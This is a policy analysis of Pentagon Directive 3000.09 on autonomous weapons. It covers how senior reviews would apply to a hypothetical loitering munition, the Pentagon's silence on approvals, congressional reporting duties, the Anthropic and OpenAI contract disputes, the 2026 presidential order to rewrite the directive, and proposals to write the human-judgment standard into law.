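The lists leave much to the officials, as the example of the loitering munition in its any-radar setting, launched here with no radio link, shows. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon won't comment on the review of any particular weapon, so outsiders can only guess what evidence would satisfy the reviewers.

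The directive includes a flow chart that shows whether a weapon needs the review. Nobody has approved this munition or anything close to it, and it isn't purely semi-autonomous. Nobody supervises it, so the exemption for supervised defence doesn't apply. It carries a warhead, so the exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force doesn't apply either. The three officials must therefore review it.

A version with a video feed and an abort button is harder to classify. Suppose it flies ahead of a group of surveillance drones and destroys the radars that guide missiles at them. A person supervises it, it attacks equipment, and it arguably defends uncrewed aircraft. Since that exemption isn't limited to local defence, a program manager could claim it. The three officials would probably reply that the munition is attacking enemy air defences, not defending the drones, but they would review it only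 if somebody submitted it to them.

Before development, a program can satisfy some review items almost entirely with documents. The testers write a plan that includes decoys and jamming, and the lawyers write a preliminary opinion. The AI item may not apply. If the munition compares signals with a stored library, as the Harpy could in the 1990s, its makers might say it contains no AI, a term the directive's glossary doesn't define. If it recognizes radars with a trained model, its makers need a plan for making that model auditable and for finding out when it fails.

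The limits on time and area are largely a matter of engineering. The designers can show that the software will not start a dive after minute 40 or outside the square. They also have to show how the munition determines its position. If an enemy jams satellite navigation and the munition drifts five kilometres without detecting the error, it will search the wrong ground while its software reports no fault. Reviewers should want to see how large the error can get and at what point the munition aborts its mission.

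The other three items call for real discretion:

- **Judgment.** The planning screen lets an operator choose the area, the window and the radar model, and it could also show known civilian radars on a map. Whether that is enough for a weapon that nobody can recall is up to the officials. They could approve it as it is, insist on a radio link, or cap the search area at five kilometres by five, and the text would support any of these. The answer might also depend on whether brigades will have two days to plan a launch or 20 minutes.
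- **Risks to non-targets.** If the munition dives only on a very close signal match, it spares more civilian radars and misses more military ones. The directive says that the design must account for the risk, but not how many missed targets a spared weather radar is worth.
- **Failures.** A fault analysis can show, for example, that the fuse arms only inside the search area and that a dying battery makes the munition safe. The analysis ends in a probability, and someone has to call it acceptable.

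Before fielding, the reviewers have test results to interpret. Suppose testers fly the munition past a civilian weather radar 60 times and it never attacks. A munition that wrongly attacked on one pass in 20 would still complete 60 passes without an error about 5 percent of the time (0.95^60 = 0.046). So the testers can be roughly 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below one in 20. To show with the same confidence that it is below one in 100, they would need about 300 error-free passes. Both estimates assume that the passes are independent and resemble real missions.

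The directive calls for testing that fits the potential consequences of a mistake, but it doesn't specify whether 60 passes are enough or 300 are needed. It makes the research under secretary responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", which Scharre expects to help answer how safe is safe enough. Answering that also depends on having enough testers. Liang reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut funding by two-thirds for the office that oversees standards for realistic operational testing.

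A good demonstration of judgment would test crews on missions they should change or refuse. The staff might give 20 crews a search area that contains an airport, or intelligence that is three weeks old, and count how many shrink the area, ask for newer images or decline to launch. If 17 crews do so, officials have to decide whether the other three reveal a problem with the weapon, the training or just those crews. The directive doesn't describe what a demonstration involves, so a much weaker exercise, in which every crew merely enters the right settings, might also count.

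The items on the interface and on training are easier to measure. Testers can stop an exercise halfway and ask each operator which setting the munition is in and what it will do next. To test reprogramming, they can plant an error in the signal library and time how long the engineers take to correct it in every stored munition, though the officials must again decide whether nine days is fast enough. Monitoring needs a named office that will notice changes such as ports near a likely battlefield installing radars with similar signals. If the munition contains AI, the officials also have to decide how a weapon with no radio link can satisfy the principle about deactivating systems that behave in unintended ways.

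The full legal review covers the munition and its intended uses. It can't establish that a particular launch is lawful, so the commander still has to judge each one.

Suppose the three officials approve, and a year later the service wants to add four more radar models to the library. That changes the target set, so someone has to decide whether the change is substantial. If the new models come from the same family of military radars, the old approval may well cover them. If one of them transmits much like a civilian air-traffic radar, the munition should go through the review again from the beginning.

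## What is publicly known about how the review has been used

The Pentagon has not named any weapon that has entered, passed or failed the senior review. In 2019 it said that no weapon had needed the review. Since reissuing the directive in 2023, it has declined to say whether that is still true.

### From "none" to no comment

The clearest official answer dates from March 2019, when a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon so far had "been required to undergo the Senior Review". That covers a little over six years. The military had autonomous weapons in service throughout that time, including the Phalanx and the Patriot, but these could count as exempt. Breaking Defense pointed out in 2023 that the statement would also be true if some programs had met the criteria for review but all of them had received waivers.

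Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, wrote for CSIS in 2022 that "no DOD organization has even tried" to get a weapon through the review. In a November 2022 passage quoted by Human Rights Watch, the Congressional Research Service wrote more cautiously that no weapon was "known to have gone through" the process, explaining that the United States was not known to be developing such weapons.

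After the new directive was issued, officials stopped saying that no weapon had gone through the review. On 30 January 2023, five days after the reissue, campaigners asked an unnamed Pentagon official whether any weapon had been reviewed in the ten years the old directive was in force. The official said the department was "constantly having conversations about weapon systems" to see whether they needed a review, but added, "I'm not able to comment on individual weapons systems." A spokesperson had already answered the same question for the first six of those years.

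Horowitz gave DefenseScoop much the same reply that summer: "we can't comment on any particular weapon systems." In September a spokesperson declined in writing to comment. When DefenseScoop asked again, and asked whether refusing to comment was official policy, the spokesperson gave no reason for not commenting and had nothing to add "regarding systems that have gone through or are currently going through" the process. That wording probably just echoes the question rather than confirming that such systems exist.

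At a conference in August 2023, a senior Pentagon specialist in autonomy and AI told DefenseScoop that "we have started" the process and that the rigor of the new version "is being put into practice". The official was unsure how much else to say "because it's not unclassified", and did not name a weapon or an outcome. This is the best public evidence that anyone has used the review, but it is weak, because "started" might mean that a weapon had reached the three officials or only that the working group had begun sorting out which programs needed the review.

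### Replicator

That same month Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, announced Replicator, a plan to field several thousand cheap, expendable drones within two years to keep pace with China. Hicks said that Replicator's systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons, which is plausible under the directive's definitions. A drone that only scouts falls outside the policy, and an armed one that waits for an operator to choose its target is semi-autonomous. Thousands of Replicator drones could therefore in principle enter service without a senior review, even though the program seemed the most likely to require one.

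In the November Associated Press article *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, Bajak (2023) reported that it was unclear whether the Pentagon was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon. A spokeswoman "would not say". But he found little dispute among scientists, industry experts and Pentagon officials that the United States would have such weapons within a few years.

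Those few years have nearly passed, and the Pentagon still isn't answering. DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024) called officials "tight-lipped" about which weapons had gone through the review and with what result. In June 2026 DefenseScoop still found the department "largely unforthcoming". The March 2026 edition of the Congressional Research Service primer reports that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing or has developed lethal autonomous weapons. It omits the earlier statement that no weapon was known to have gone through the review. The service may have learned something new, but more likely it removed the statement because it couldn't check it.

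### Why the public record might be empty

If the Pentagon said "none" whenever that was true, a refusal to comment would reveal that the answer had changed. It may have begun declining every time in 2023 so that its refusals would reveal nothing. But it had answered freely in 2019, so it is also reasonable to suspect that it stopped because the answer had changed. The refusal doesn't confirm this, because the directive and the officials in charge of it had changed too.

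The simplest explanation for the empty record is that hardly anyone proposed a weapon that needed the review. This fits what Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy fighter pilot, told Bajak in 2023 about the Pentagon's AI: "There's no AI running around on its own." The technology is part of the reason. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that it is much easier to demonstrate software that accurately targets ships or planes than software that attacks individual people, let alone software that decides whether a person is a combatant. But technology can't fully explain it, since the Harpy is decades old and, if the 2019 statement is right, no American equivalent came up for review in the directive's first six years.

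Some programs have remained semi-autonomous. Horowitz describes the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets designed to fly alongside piloted ones, as autonomous in much of their flying while a human pilot still oversees the use of force. He then imagines a second generation that would find and attack enemy bombers by itself. Outsiders can't tell whether designers stop short of that to avoid the directive's review or for reasons unrelated to the directive, such as commanders wanting a person involved or the software not being ready.

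The process may also have discouraged people from applying. Allen took the lack of applicants as perhaps the strongest proof of the review's rigor, but it could also mean that no one needed approval or that people believed no one could get it. He and Horowitz also disagree about the burden. Allen stressed how much evidence each requirement in the 2012 version called for, on top of the three signatures. Horowitz calls the reviews "a simple checklist, based on rules that already exist". Both descriptions may be fair, since any decent weapon should meet the requirements, but getting signatures from three of the department's busiest people is harder.

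Other programs may have missed the review because of the gap in the buying process that Scharre noticed. If nobody asked whether a weapon needed the review, a spokesperson could truthfully say that nobody had required one.

Finally, the approvals may be secret. This is unlikely for the period before March 2019, because the spokesperson would have had to be wrong or uninformed. It is entirely possible for the years since 2023, and the remark that the process is "not unclassified" gives it some support. The evidence up to 2019 favours the explanation that there were few proposals, with misunderstanding and a weak filing system contributing. The evidence after 2023 is too weak to choose between the explanations.

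### The belief that the directive is a ban

Horowitz writes that before the directive's reissue, advocacy groups seemed to picture the Pentagon "stockpiling killer robots in the basement", while inside the Pentagon "many believed that autonomous weapon systems were prohibited". Others thought the directive required a human in the loop, or that it restricted research, prototypes and experiments.

The mistaken belief that research prototypes need senior approval could do the most damage to a program. An engineer who holds it may never build the prototype that would have shown whether the weapon was worth submitting for review. There would be no refusal on file, because nobody would have asked for approval.

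Horowitz argues that such myths are holding back the military's use of autonomy because people fear the bureaucracy, not because the technology is limited. He doesn't name a program that the myths delayed or cancelled. The nearest thing to a documented case is Colonel Pelini, who worked on counter-drone weapons and believed that policy forbade what it exempted, but even his remarks don't show that a particular weapon was affected. Horowitz also has a stake, since his office rewrote the directive and he would presumably rather blame a misreading of it than the review itself. But his claim that the belief was widespread is credible, because senior officers voiced it in public and Kahn described Pentagon leaders who treated the 2012 review as a barricade.

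He says the 2023 reissue didn't fully solve the problem. He wants the Pentagon to explain the policy better to its own people, and to talk about human responsibility for the use of force instead of humans in the loop. A single acknowledged approval would do more than either to persuade a nervous program manager, because it would prove that a weapon can pass the review, but the Pentagon's refusal to discuss individual weapons rules that out.

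### What Congress has to be told

Congress has asked for the answers that reporters couldn't get. U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, part of the annual defense authorization act, requires the secretary of defense to report every year on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The first report was due by 31 December 2025, and the duty ends on 31 December 2029. Each report has to list the weapons that:

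- senior officials have approved under the directive, with dates
- have received a waiver of the senior review, with dates
- are under review
- did not win approval

The reports must be unclassified, though they may have a classified annex. They go to the congressional defense committees, and the section does not require anyone to publish them. The unclassified part can also be short and leave all the important information to the annex.

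The secretary also decides how far back the first report reaches, because it covers "all relevant time periods, as determined by the Secretary". If it covered only the period since January 2023, it would add nothing to the 2019 statement about the directive's first decade. The section's title mentions deployment, but none of the four lists covers where the military has sent a weapon or how many it has. The report would also omit any weapon that the Pentagon classes as semi-autonomous.

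*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* deals mainly with waivers. The secretary must notify the same committees within 30 days of any waiver under the directive, describe the weapon, explain why it needed the waiver, and say how long the waiver is likely to last. The directive sets no expiry date for waivers, so the notice at least puts an expected duration on record. The notification requirement is now a permanent part of the US Code.

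The same section extends three of the four lists in the annual report to legal reviews, so the committees should learn if the Pentagon waives one. The 2012 directive did not allow such waivers, but the 2023 text no longer expressly forbids them. The fourth list, of approvals, was not extended. If the law is read literally, a new supervised ship defence that is exempt from the senior review could appear on the lists while lawyers were examining it and disappear once they approved it.

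No report under section 1066 appears to be public. The Congressional Research Service described the reporting duty twelve weeks after the first deadline but cited no report. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have delivered a report that the committees have not released. The second report is due at the end of December 2026. Both sections also apply to any successor to the directive, so the rewrite ordered in June can't end the duties by itself. If the rewrite abolished the senior review, however, the reports would have little left to list.

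If the committees published a full report, including the annex, and all four lists were empty, that would rule out secret approvals and waivers for the period it covered. It wouldn't show whether the services had no use for such weapons, designed their weapons to avoid the review, or wrongly thought such weapons were illegal. The working group's files would be more useful for that, because they should show how many programs asked whether they needed the review, what the group told them, and which of them then dropped or redesigned the weapon. Neither law requires those files.

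Neither law requires the Pentagon to explain why officials approved a weapon. When a weapon passes the review, the committees get only a name and a date, though they do get a rationale if the Pentagon skips the review. Even a complete set of reports therefore wouldn't show what level of human judgment the three officials had accepted as appropriate.

### Whether the reviewers have the staff and the time

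The Pentagon has published no figures on how many people work on senior reviews or how long a review takes. The closest thing to an outside audit is a report on a related subject, the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" work, which aims to make AI systems safe and trustworthy and to apply the ethical principles of 2020. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published the report on 14 October 2026.

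GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2022 plan of 64 tasks, led by the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the audit, reports that the office's records showed 29 tasks still incomplete by April 2026. About 55 percent were therefore complete. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) notes that the Pentagon had aimed for 76 percent by the end of fiscal 2025.

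*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reports that the office had filled three of its ten authorized Responsible AI posts as of February 2026. Bot Mutiny quotes GAO's finding that the office was "unlikely to fill vacant positions" while it reorganized. The council that coordinates the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter. GAO recommended that the office write a charter and deal with the staffing problem, and the Pentagon agreed to both.

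GAO's findings don't measure the senior review, which the under secretary for policy runs. GAO examined a different office and a much broader program, with 378 reported uses of AI across the department. Its survey covered one use of AI in each of ten parts of the military, and GAO warns against generalizing from it.

The two overlap in places. The AI office has a seat on the working group that advises the three officials, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), published when the group was new. The Responsible AI staff also write the tools for checking a weapon's AI against the ethical principles, and that check is on the officials' lists. GAO's sample also included weapons for target recognition, according to Eisner's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report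 shows* (2026).

Two complaints from the survey would matter in a real review. The Marine Corps told GAO that it couldn't get Responsible AI tools on classified systems, where much of the work on a new weapon probably happens. The Air Force said that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data and algorithms. The directive requires auditable technology, so a munition built around such a model could have trouble passing, or reviewers would have to rely heavily on the maker's claims about it.

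A shortage of operational testers would be a bigger problem, because so many items on the pre-fielding list depend on test results. The proposed budget cut makes such a shortage more likely. In a related staffing question in June 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new Pentagon organization, had anyone dedicated to preventing civilian harm as it developed, tested and fielded weapons. He requested a reply by 26 June.

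### The scale now planned

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters meant to speed up the use of drones and robots across the military (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would have "service-like authorities", which suggests that it could buy weapons as well as direct their use. Hegseth wants operators, engineers and entrepreneurs to "learn, adapt, and rapidly iterate", with decisions and money closer to front-line units. A one-year team called Project Agincourt is preparing for the command.

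By contrast, the senior review sends certain decisions up to three officials in Washington. Large numbers of drones needn't overwhelm them, because they approve a type of weapon, and ten thousand identical munitions need no more reviews than ten. Many types of weapon and frequent updates are harder to handle. If the command fields 30 types of autonomous munition and updates the software of each once a month, someone has to decide 360 times a year whether an update makes the weapon substantially different from the approved version. If one update in 20 does, that means 18 new two-stage reviews a year.

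Allen anticipated this problem in 2022, warning that the review could go from a formidable barrier to an insurmountable one if weapons had to repeat it every time a machine-learning model was retrained. He suggested that the officials approve the process for collecting new training data and testing updates, and specify in advance which new features would need another review. He compared this to how regulators handle software updates in cars. His approach would save a great deal of time, but the three officials would be approving some weapons whose later behaviour they had never examined, so the testers who checked each update would carry more of the responsibility.

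The command doesn't exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's initial operations. The Pentagon plans to discuss the new buying powers with Congress before the end of December and to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. The memo says the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't pass the required legislation.

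## How firmly the standard binds the Pentagon and its suppliers

The judgment standard is Pentagon policy, so the Pentagon can change it. A deputy secretary of defense signed each version of Directive 3000.09, and a deputy secretary could amend or cancel it the same way. The Pentagon wouldn't have to publish a draft and invite comments, as most federal agencies must for a new regulation, because the law exempts military functions from that procedure.

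Inside the department, the directive works like any other order. A program manager who skips the senior review risks losing the program, and an officer who neglects a duty the directive assigns can face discipline. Outsiders can do very little to enforce it. Suppose a radar-hunting munition hits a clinic, and investigators find that the crew launched it in the wrong mode because the display was confusing. The display breaches the directive, but the clinic's owner can't sue over the breach, because the directive is an internal instruction that gives outsiders no rights. An ordinary claim for damages would probably fail too, since US law shields the government from claims over wartime combat and harm in foreign countries.

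Directive 3000.09 also covers only the Defense Department's own components. It doesn't apply to the CIA, which has flown armed drones, or to domestic agencies such as the FBI and the Border Patrol. If the CIA bought the same munition, the directive wouldn't require a readable display, realistic tests or the approval of three senior officials, though the CIA may have internal rules of its own.

### What would remain without the directive

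The law of war binds US forces whatever the directive requires. Its rules come from treaties and custom, and US criminal law punishes the most serious violations. If the Pentagon deleted the sentence on human judgment, a commander launching a munition on a 40-minute search would still have to decide whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive and take feasible precautions.

The deletion would matter earlier, while engineers were building the weapon. The law of war forbids indiscriminate weapons, but it doesn't require a manufacturer to show operators which mode a munition is in. Policy imposes that requirement, along with the senior review and the requirement to show, before fielding, that crews can exercise judgment with the weapon. Without these requirements, a commander would have the same legal duties but possibly much worse means of fulfilling them.

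The 1977 protocol obliges its members to conduct legal reviews of new weapons, but the United States never ratified it, and American reviews rest largely on Pentagon policy. The department could therefore drop the reviews, but it would still be bound by the rules that lawyers check the weapons against.

### "Any lawful use"

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that called for "becoming an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components", as NOTUS quotes it. It also required officials to put "any lawful use" language into the department's contracts for AI services within 180 days. Companies that sell AI models usually have policies that forbid certain uses. Under the new language, they could no longer forbid military uses that the law allows.

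A clause that allows "any lawful use", with no further limits, gives a supplier the protection of statutes, the Constitution and the law of war, but not of Directive 3000.09. Suppose a service fields an autonomous munition that runs on a company's model and never asks for the senior review. The service has broken department policy, but not necessarily the law. On the ordinary reading of the clause, the company would have no ground to object.

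### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to accept that language without exceptions. The military was already using Claude, including in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Anthropic accepted most military work but would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to power fully autonomous weapons.

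Dario Amodei, the chief executive, explained the second limit in a public statement on 26 February: "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons." His objection was to the models of early 2026 rather than to autonomous weapons in principle. He said such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and that the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable.

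The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department did not want to use AI to develop "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement". He wrote that it wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. The lawsuits concern how the government treated the company, so they can't settle what the directive requires.

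The two sides described different weapons, so I don't think they were fighting over one that neither wanted. Anthropic meant weapons that take people out of the loop entirely and automate both selecting and attacking targets. A radar-hunting munition with no radio link plausibly fits that description from the moment of launch. But it also has "human involvement", since a commander chose the area, the time and the type of radar. Parnell's statement therefore allowed for a weapon that Anthropic's limit would probably have excluded, and that the directive permits if the three officials approve it.

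The larger disagreement was about who decides how the military may use a supplier's product. The Pentagon argues that voters can hold a government responsible for how it fights but can't do the same to a software company. It also has reason to fear that a supplier might withdraw a tool during an operation. In Anthropic's favor, the maker of a product often knows best where it fails, and a company may decline to sell its product for a use it considers unsafe. These arguments conflict less than the dispute suggests. A limit that both parties accept before signing gives the supplier no power to interfere on the day of an attack, although it does rule out some attacks in advance.

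### What OpenAI's contract holds in place

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the night of 27 February and published some of the wording the next day. The contract allows "all lawful purposes" and adds two sentences about weapons. Under the first, the Pentagon will not use OpenAI's system to independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The second cites Directive 3000.09 by date (25 January 2023) as requiring rigorous verification, validation and testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment.

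The first sentence protects less than it seems to. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to allow human judgment, and the United States has spent years arguing in Geneva that this differs from human control. If the contract uses "control" in the American sense, department policy hardly ever requires it, so the limit hardly ever applies. The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon partly by the operator's control over which targets it attacks, but it doesn't require any weapon to be semi-autonomous. A generous reader could take "human control" as loose shorthand for the judgment standard, but the published sentences don't mention judgment, so OpenAI would have to argue for that reading.

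OpenAI said the date in the contract ties the Pentagon to the 2023 text, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so a later change wouldn't loosen the limits. That is a fair reading of the sentence on testing, which includes the date. But the sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, which would normally mean whatever policy is in force at the time. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the two sentences should be read together, while the Pentagon's could argue that the drafters knew how to add a date and did so only once.

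If the Pentagon reissued the directive without the rule that weapons must be tested against an enemy who adapts, a supplier whose contract requires only use "in line with department policy" would lose that protection the same day. The supplier could still object if a unit ignored the remaining rules, but the clause wouldn't protect it from changes to the rules themselves. A supplier whose contract names the 2023 version could insist on the old tests, at least for weapons that use its own model. But the 2023 version only sets procedures for autonomous weapons and still allows them, so a supplier that wants a prohibition has to write one into the contract, which is roughly what Anthropic asked for.

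All such clauses have two weaknesses. They bind only the parties, so if one supplier refuses a job, the Pentagon can buy a different model for it. And a supplier can enforce them only if it learns of a breach, which may happen on a classified network. OpenAI partly addressed the second problem by saying it would run its models only in the cloud, not on devices in the field. Regardless of policy, a model on a distant server can't guide a munition that has no radio link, though it could still choose targets for a drone that has one.

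### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House can easily change the policy on which the OpenAI agreement rests. Three months after the agreement, on 5 June, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. Section 3(a) required the Pentagon to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. The old version had been due for renewal after ten years.

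The White House said the update should keep pace with what AI systems can do, ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects "the chain of command and operational authorities", and stay consistent with the policy in the memorandum's second section. The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment". Its closest equivalent is a complaint that America's competitors use AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". It also says that commanders remain responsible and accountable, but the obligations in that passage concern free speech, bias, surveillance and privacy, not the use of force.

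Respecting the chain of command and exercising judgment are different requirements. The memorandum defines the chain of command as the properly designated people through whom authority passes, so an order meets the first requirement if the right person gave it. An authorized commander who launches a munition without considering what else is in the search area has still respected the chain of command. The judgment standard concerns whether that commander could have known enough to decide well.

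The policy section that the new directive has to match could either weaken or strengthen it. One part calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and a program manager might well count the senior review as one of these barriers. Another requires AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, with rigorous testing. The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including "outside intended operating conditions". That is reasonable for most software, but under the 2023 directive a munition that drifts out of its search area should stop or get new input from an operator, not carry on. The drafters would therefore need to count a safe shutdown as good performance.

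The memorandum also limits what suppliers can do. It requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A company that discovered a breach of its terms could still complain or go to court, but it couldn't switch the model off. Under Section 3(b), agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies whose conduct is repeatedly inconsistent with the policy. Agencies can make exceptions for up to a year at a time. The memorandum doesn't name Anthropic, but these provisions seem to respond to the dispute in February.

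Under its final section, the memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so outsiders cannot sue if the Pentagon misses the 90-day deadline.

### The administration's reasons and Gallego's objections

The administration argues mainly that the military needs to adopt AI faster. The memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption and left the military dependent on single vendors while rivals built autonomous systems. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the order as a way to get the most advanced and secure AI to the armed forces while ensuring that they use it responsibly. Neither argument is evidence of a flaw in the sentence on human judgment, and both apply more directly to the approvals around it. Many people in the Pentagon mistakenly believe that the directive bans autonomous weapons, which gives the complaint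 about bureaucracy some support.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth a week after the order. Gallego (2026) focused more on military risk than on the morality of machines that kill. He warned that if the Pentagon weakens its safeguards in a hurry, autonomous weapons may hit American troops, allied forces or civilians in countries that host US bases. Those countries could then restrict American access to bases or airspace. An enemy who understood this would have a reason to cause such a strike by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly.

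In this last step of the letter, Gallego presents a safety rule as a defence against deliberate attack. An enemy that tricked a munition into striking a host country's airport radar might do the United States more damage than if it had shot the munition down. The 2023 directive already requires tests against decoys, jamming and tampering, and Gallego worried that 90 days left too little time to analyse the effects of loosening such rules.

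He asked six questions, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, whether the Pentagon had studied this kind of manipulation, and how often it briefed allies about autonomous weapons on or crossing their territory. His questions covered both weapons and software that recommends targets. When NOTUS spoke to him the following week, Hegseth's office had not replied.

Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 version, told NOTUS that he was less concerned about an update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. Commanders have the strongest interest in reliability when failures would hurt their own forces, and a weaker one when failures would hurt people far away. Gallego's concern about host countries falls somewhere between these two cases.

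### No published rewrite by early December

The deadline passed on 3 September 2026. As of 6 December, no new version of the directive appears to have been published, so the January 2023 text is still the latest public version. Vincent did not mention a new directive in a 2 December report on the Pentagon's deadlines for its new drone command.

The delay has several possible explanations, and the public evidence doesn't strongly favour any of them. The Pentagon may be late, as departments often are with presidential deadlines. It may be waiting for Congress, which is considering requirements that a new directive would have to reflect. Or it may have issued a text it hasn't released. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex within the same 90 days, though this is separate from the directive.

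Congress should learn of a change even if the public doesn't. Section 251 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2024 requires the secretary of defense to notify the defense committees within 30 days after changing the directive. The committees can respond by holding hearings, cutting funding or writing a new law, but they get no vote on the change itself.

### Putting the phrase into a statute

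Some members of Congress want to put the standard in law so that the Pentagon can't remove it. In a letter to the armed services committees, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) complained that "appropriate levels of human judgment" is undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time "with no vote in Congress". It asked for a statutory requirement of "meaningful human oversight" instead.

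The Senate Armed Services Committee adopted the second half of this complaint more readily than the first. Its draft of the annual defense authorization act, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", as quoted by Liang. A system's design and military use would also have to leave commanders and operators with "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. A separate provision would essentially ban using AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026).

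The first of these phrases subtly changes the standard. The directive requires weapons that *allow* people to exercise judgment, whereas the Senate bill would require the Pentagon to ensure that people *exercise* it. If an operator approved 1,080 targets in a shift by reflex, the weapon might still comply with the directive, but the department would be violating the bill. To comply, it would have to check how operators use the weapon as well as how the weapon is designed.

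The bill would leave "appropriate" as vague as before, since, as NOTUS points out, it doesn't describe what the human judgment would look like. The Pentagon would presumably keep deciding how much is enough. The committee did add other requirements. According to Liang, systems would have to allow human supervision, include ways to intervene or end an attack, have fail-safes that enable manual control, and give their controllers adequate monitoring data. The bill would also write the existing review process into law, create a repository for failures and near misses, and forbid using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

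Read strictly, those requirements would rule out a munition that nobody can contact after launch, which the directive permits. That would be a strange result for a bill that, in Liang's account, largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. One of the bill's sources suggests a looser reading. Liang reports that the committee took substantial portions from a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Kelly's text, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), requires that people be able to supervise, intervene in or terminate the use of force, "guaranteeing human responsibility when appropriate given system design". Those last words could excuse a weapon whose design leaves no way to intervene, and because the manufacturer chooses the design, they could excuse almost anything.

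Kelly's text also defines the use of force as kinetic force, lethal or not. The directive covers non-kinetic force as well, so a weapon that jams radars would fall under the directive but apparently outside Kelly's definition.

O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that Kelly's provision, if it becomes law, would codify the directive and effectively override the June order. "Override" is too strong a word for most of the directive, because the Pentagon could still change the definitions, the exemptions and much of the testing policy, as long as the result met the statute. But it couldn't delete the judgment standard, and the senior review would have a basis in law.

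A statute would also change what suppliers' contracts mean. If Congress required human judgment, using AI without it would no longer be a "lawful use", and a company that had signed the Pentagon's standard language with no exceptions of its own could cite the statute. This seems to me the bill's largest practical effect on suppliers, because it would apply to every such contract at once, whichever version of the directive a lawyer had cited. Outsiders would gain less, since the clinic's owner would probably still have no case unless Congress gave outsiders a right to sue. A law addressed to the Pentagon also still wouldn't cover the CIA.

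Other members of Congress prefer the word "responsibility" to "judgment". The *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), which Representative Don Beyer drafted in July, would require "appropriate levels of human command responsibility". Responsibility is easier to establish than judgment, because an investigator can find out who commanded the unit without knowing what that person was thinking. But responsibility matters mostly after an attack, and a commander can be fully responsible for a launch that nobody thought about.

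### The case for leaving it as policy

A fixed law also has drawbacks. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology may be outdated within six months. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general who favours oversight by Congress, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the hard part of limiting planning software would be "loosening the restrictions in a timely fashion" as the technology improves. The Pentagon can correct a bad definition by signing a revised policy, but Congress usually gets only one chance a year, in a wide-ranging defence bill.

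This is a strong argument against putting detailed test procedures in a statute, but a weak one against putting the judgment standard there. The standard's sentence is so general that only one word of it has changed since 2012, even as modern AI developed. Horowitz, who wanted the 2023 directive to adapt to new technology, also told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by passing a law enshrining "the centrality of the human" in decisions on force. The two positions are consistent if the statute sets the principle and the directive supplies the detail. The Senate draft puts both in the statute, and its requirement for manual control could become outdated much sooner than its requirement for judgment.

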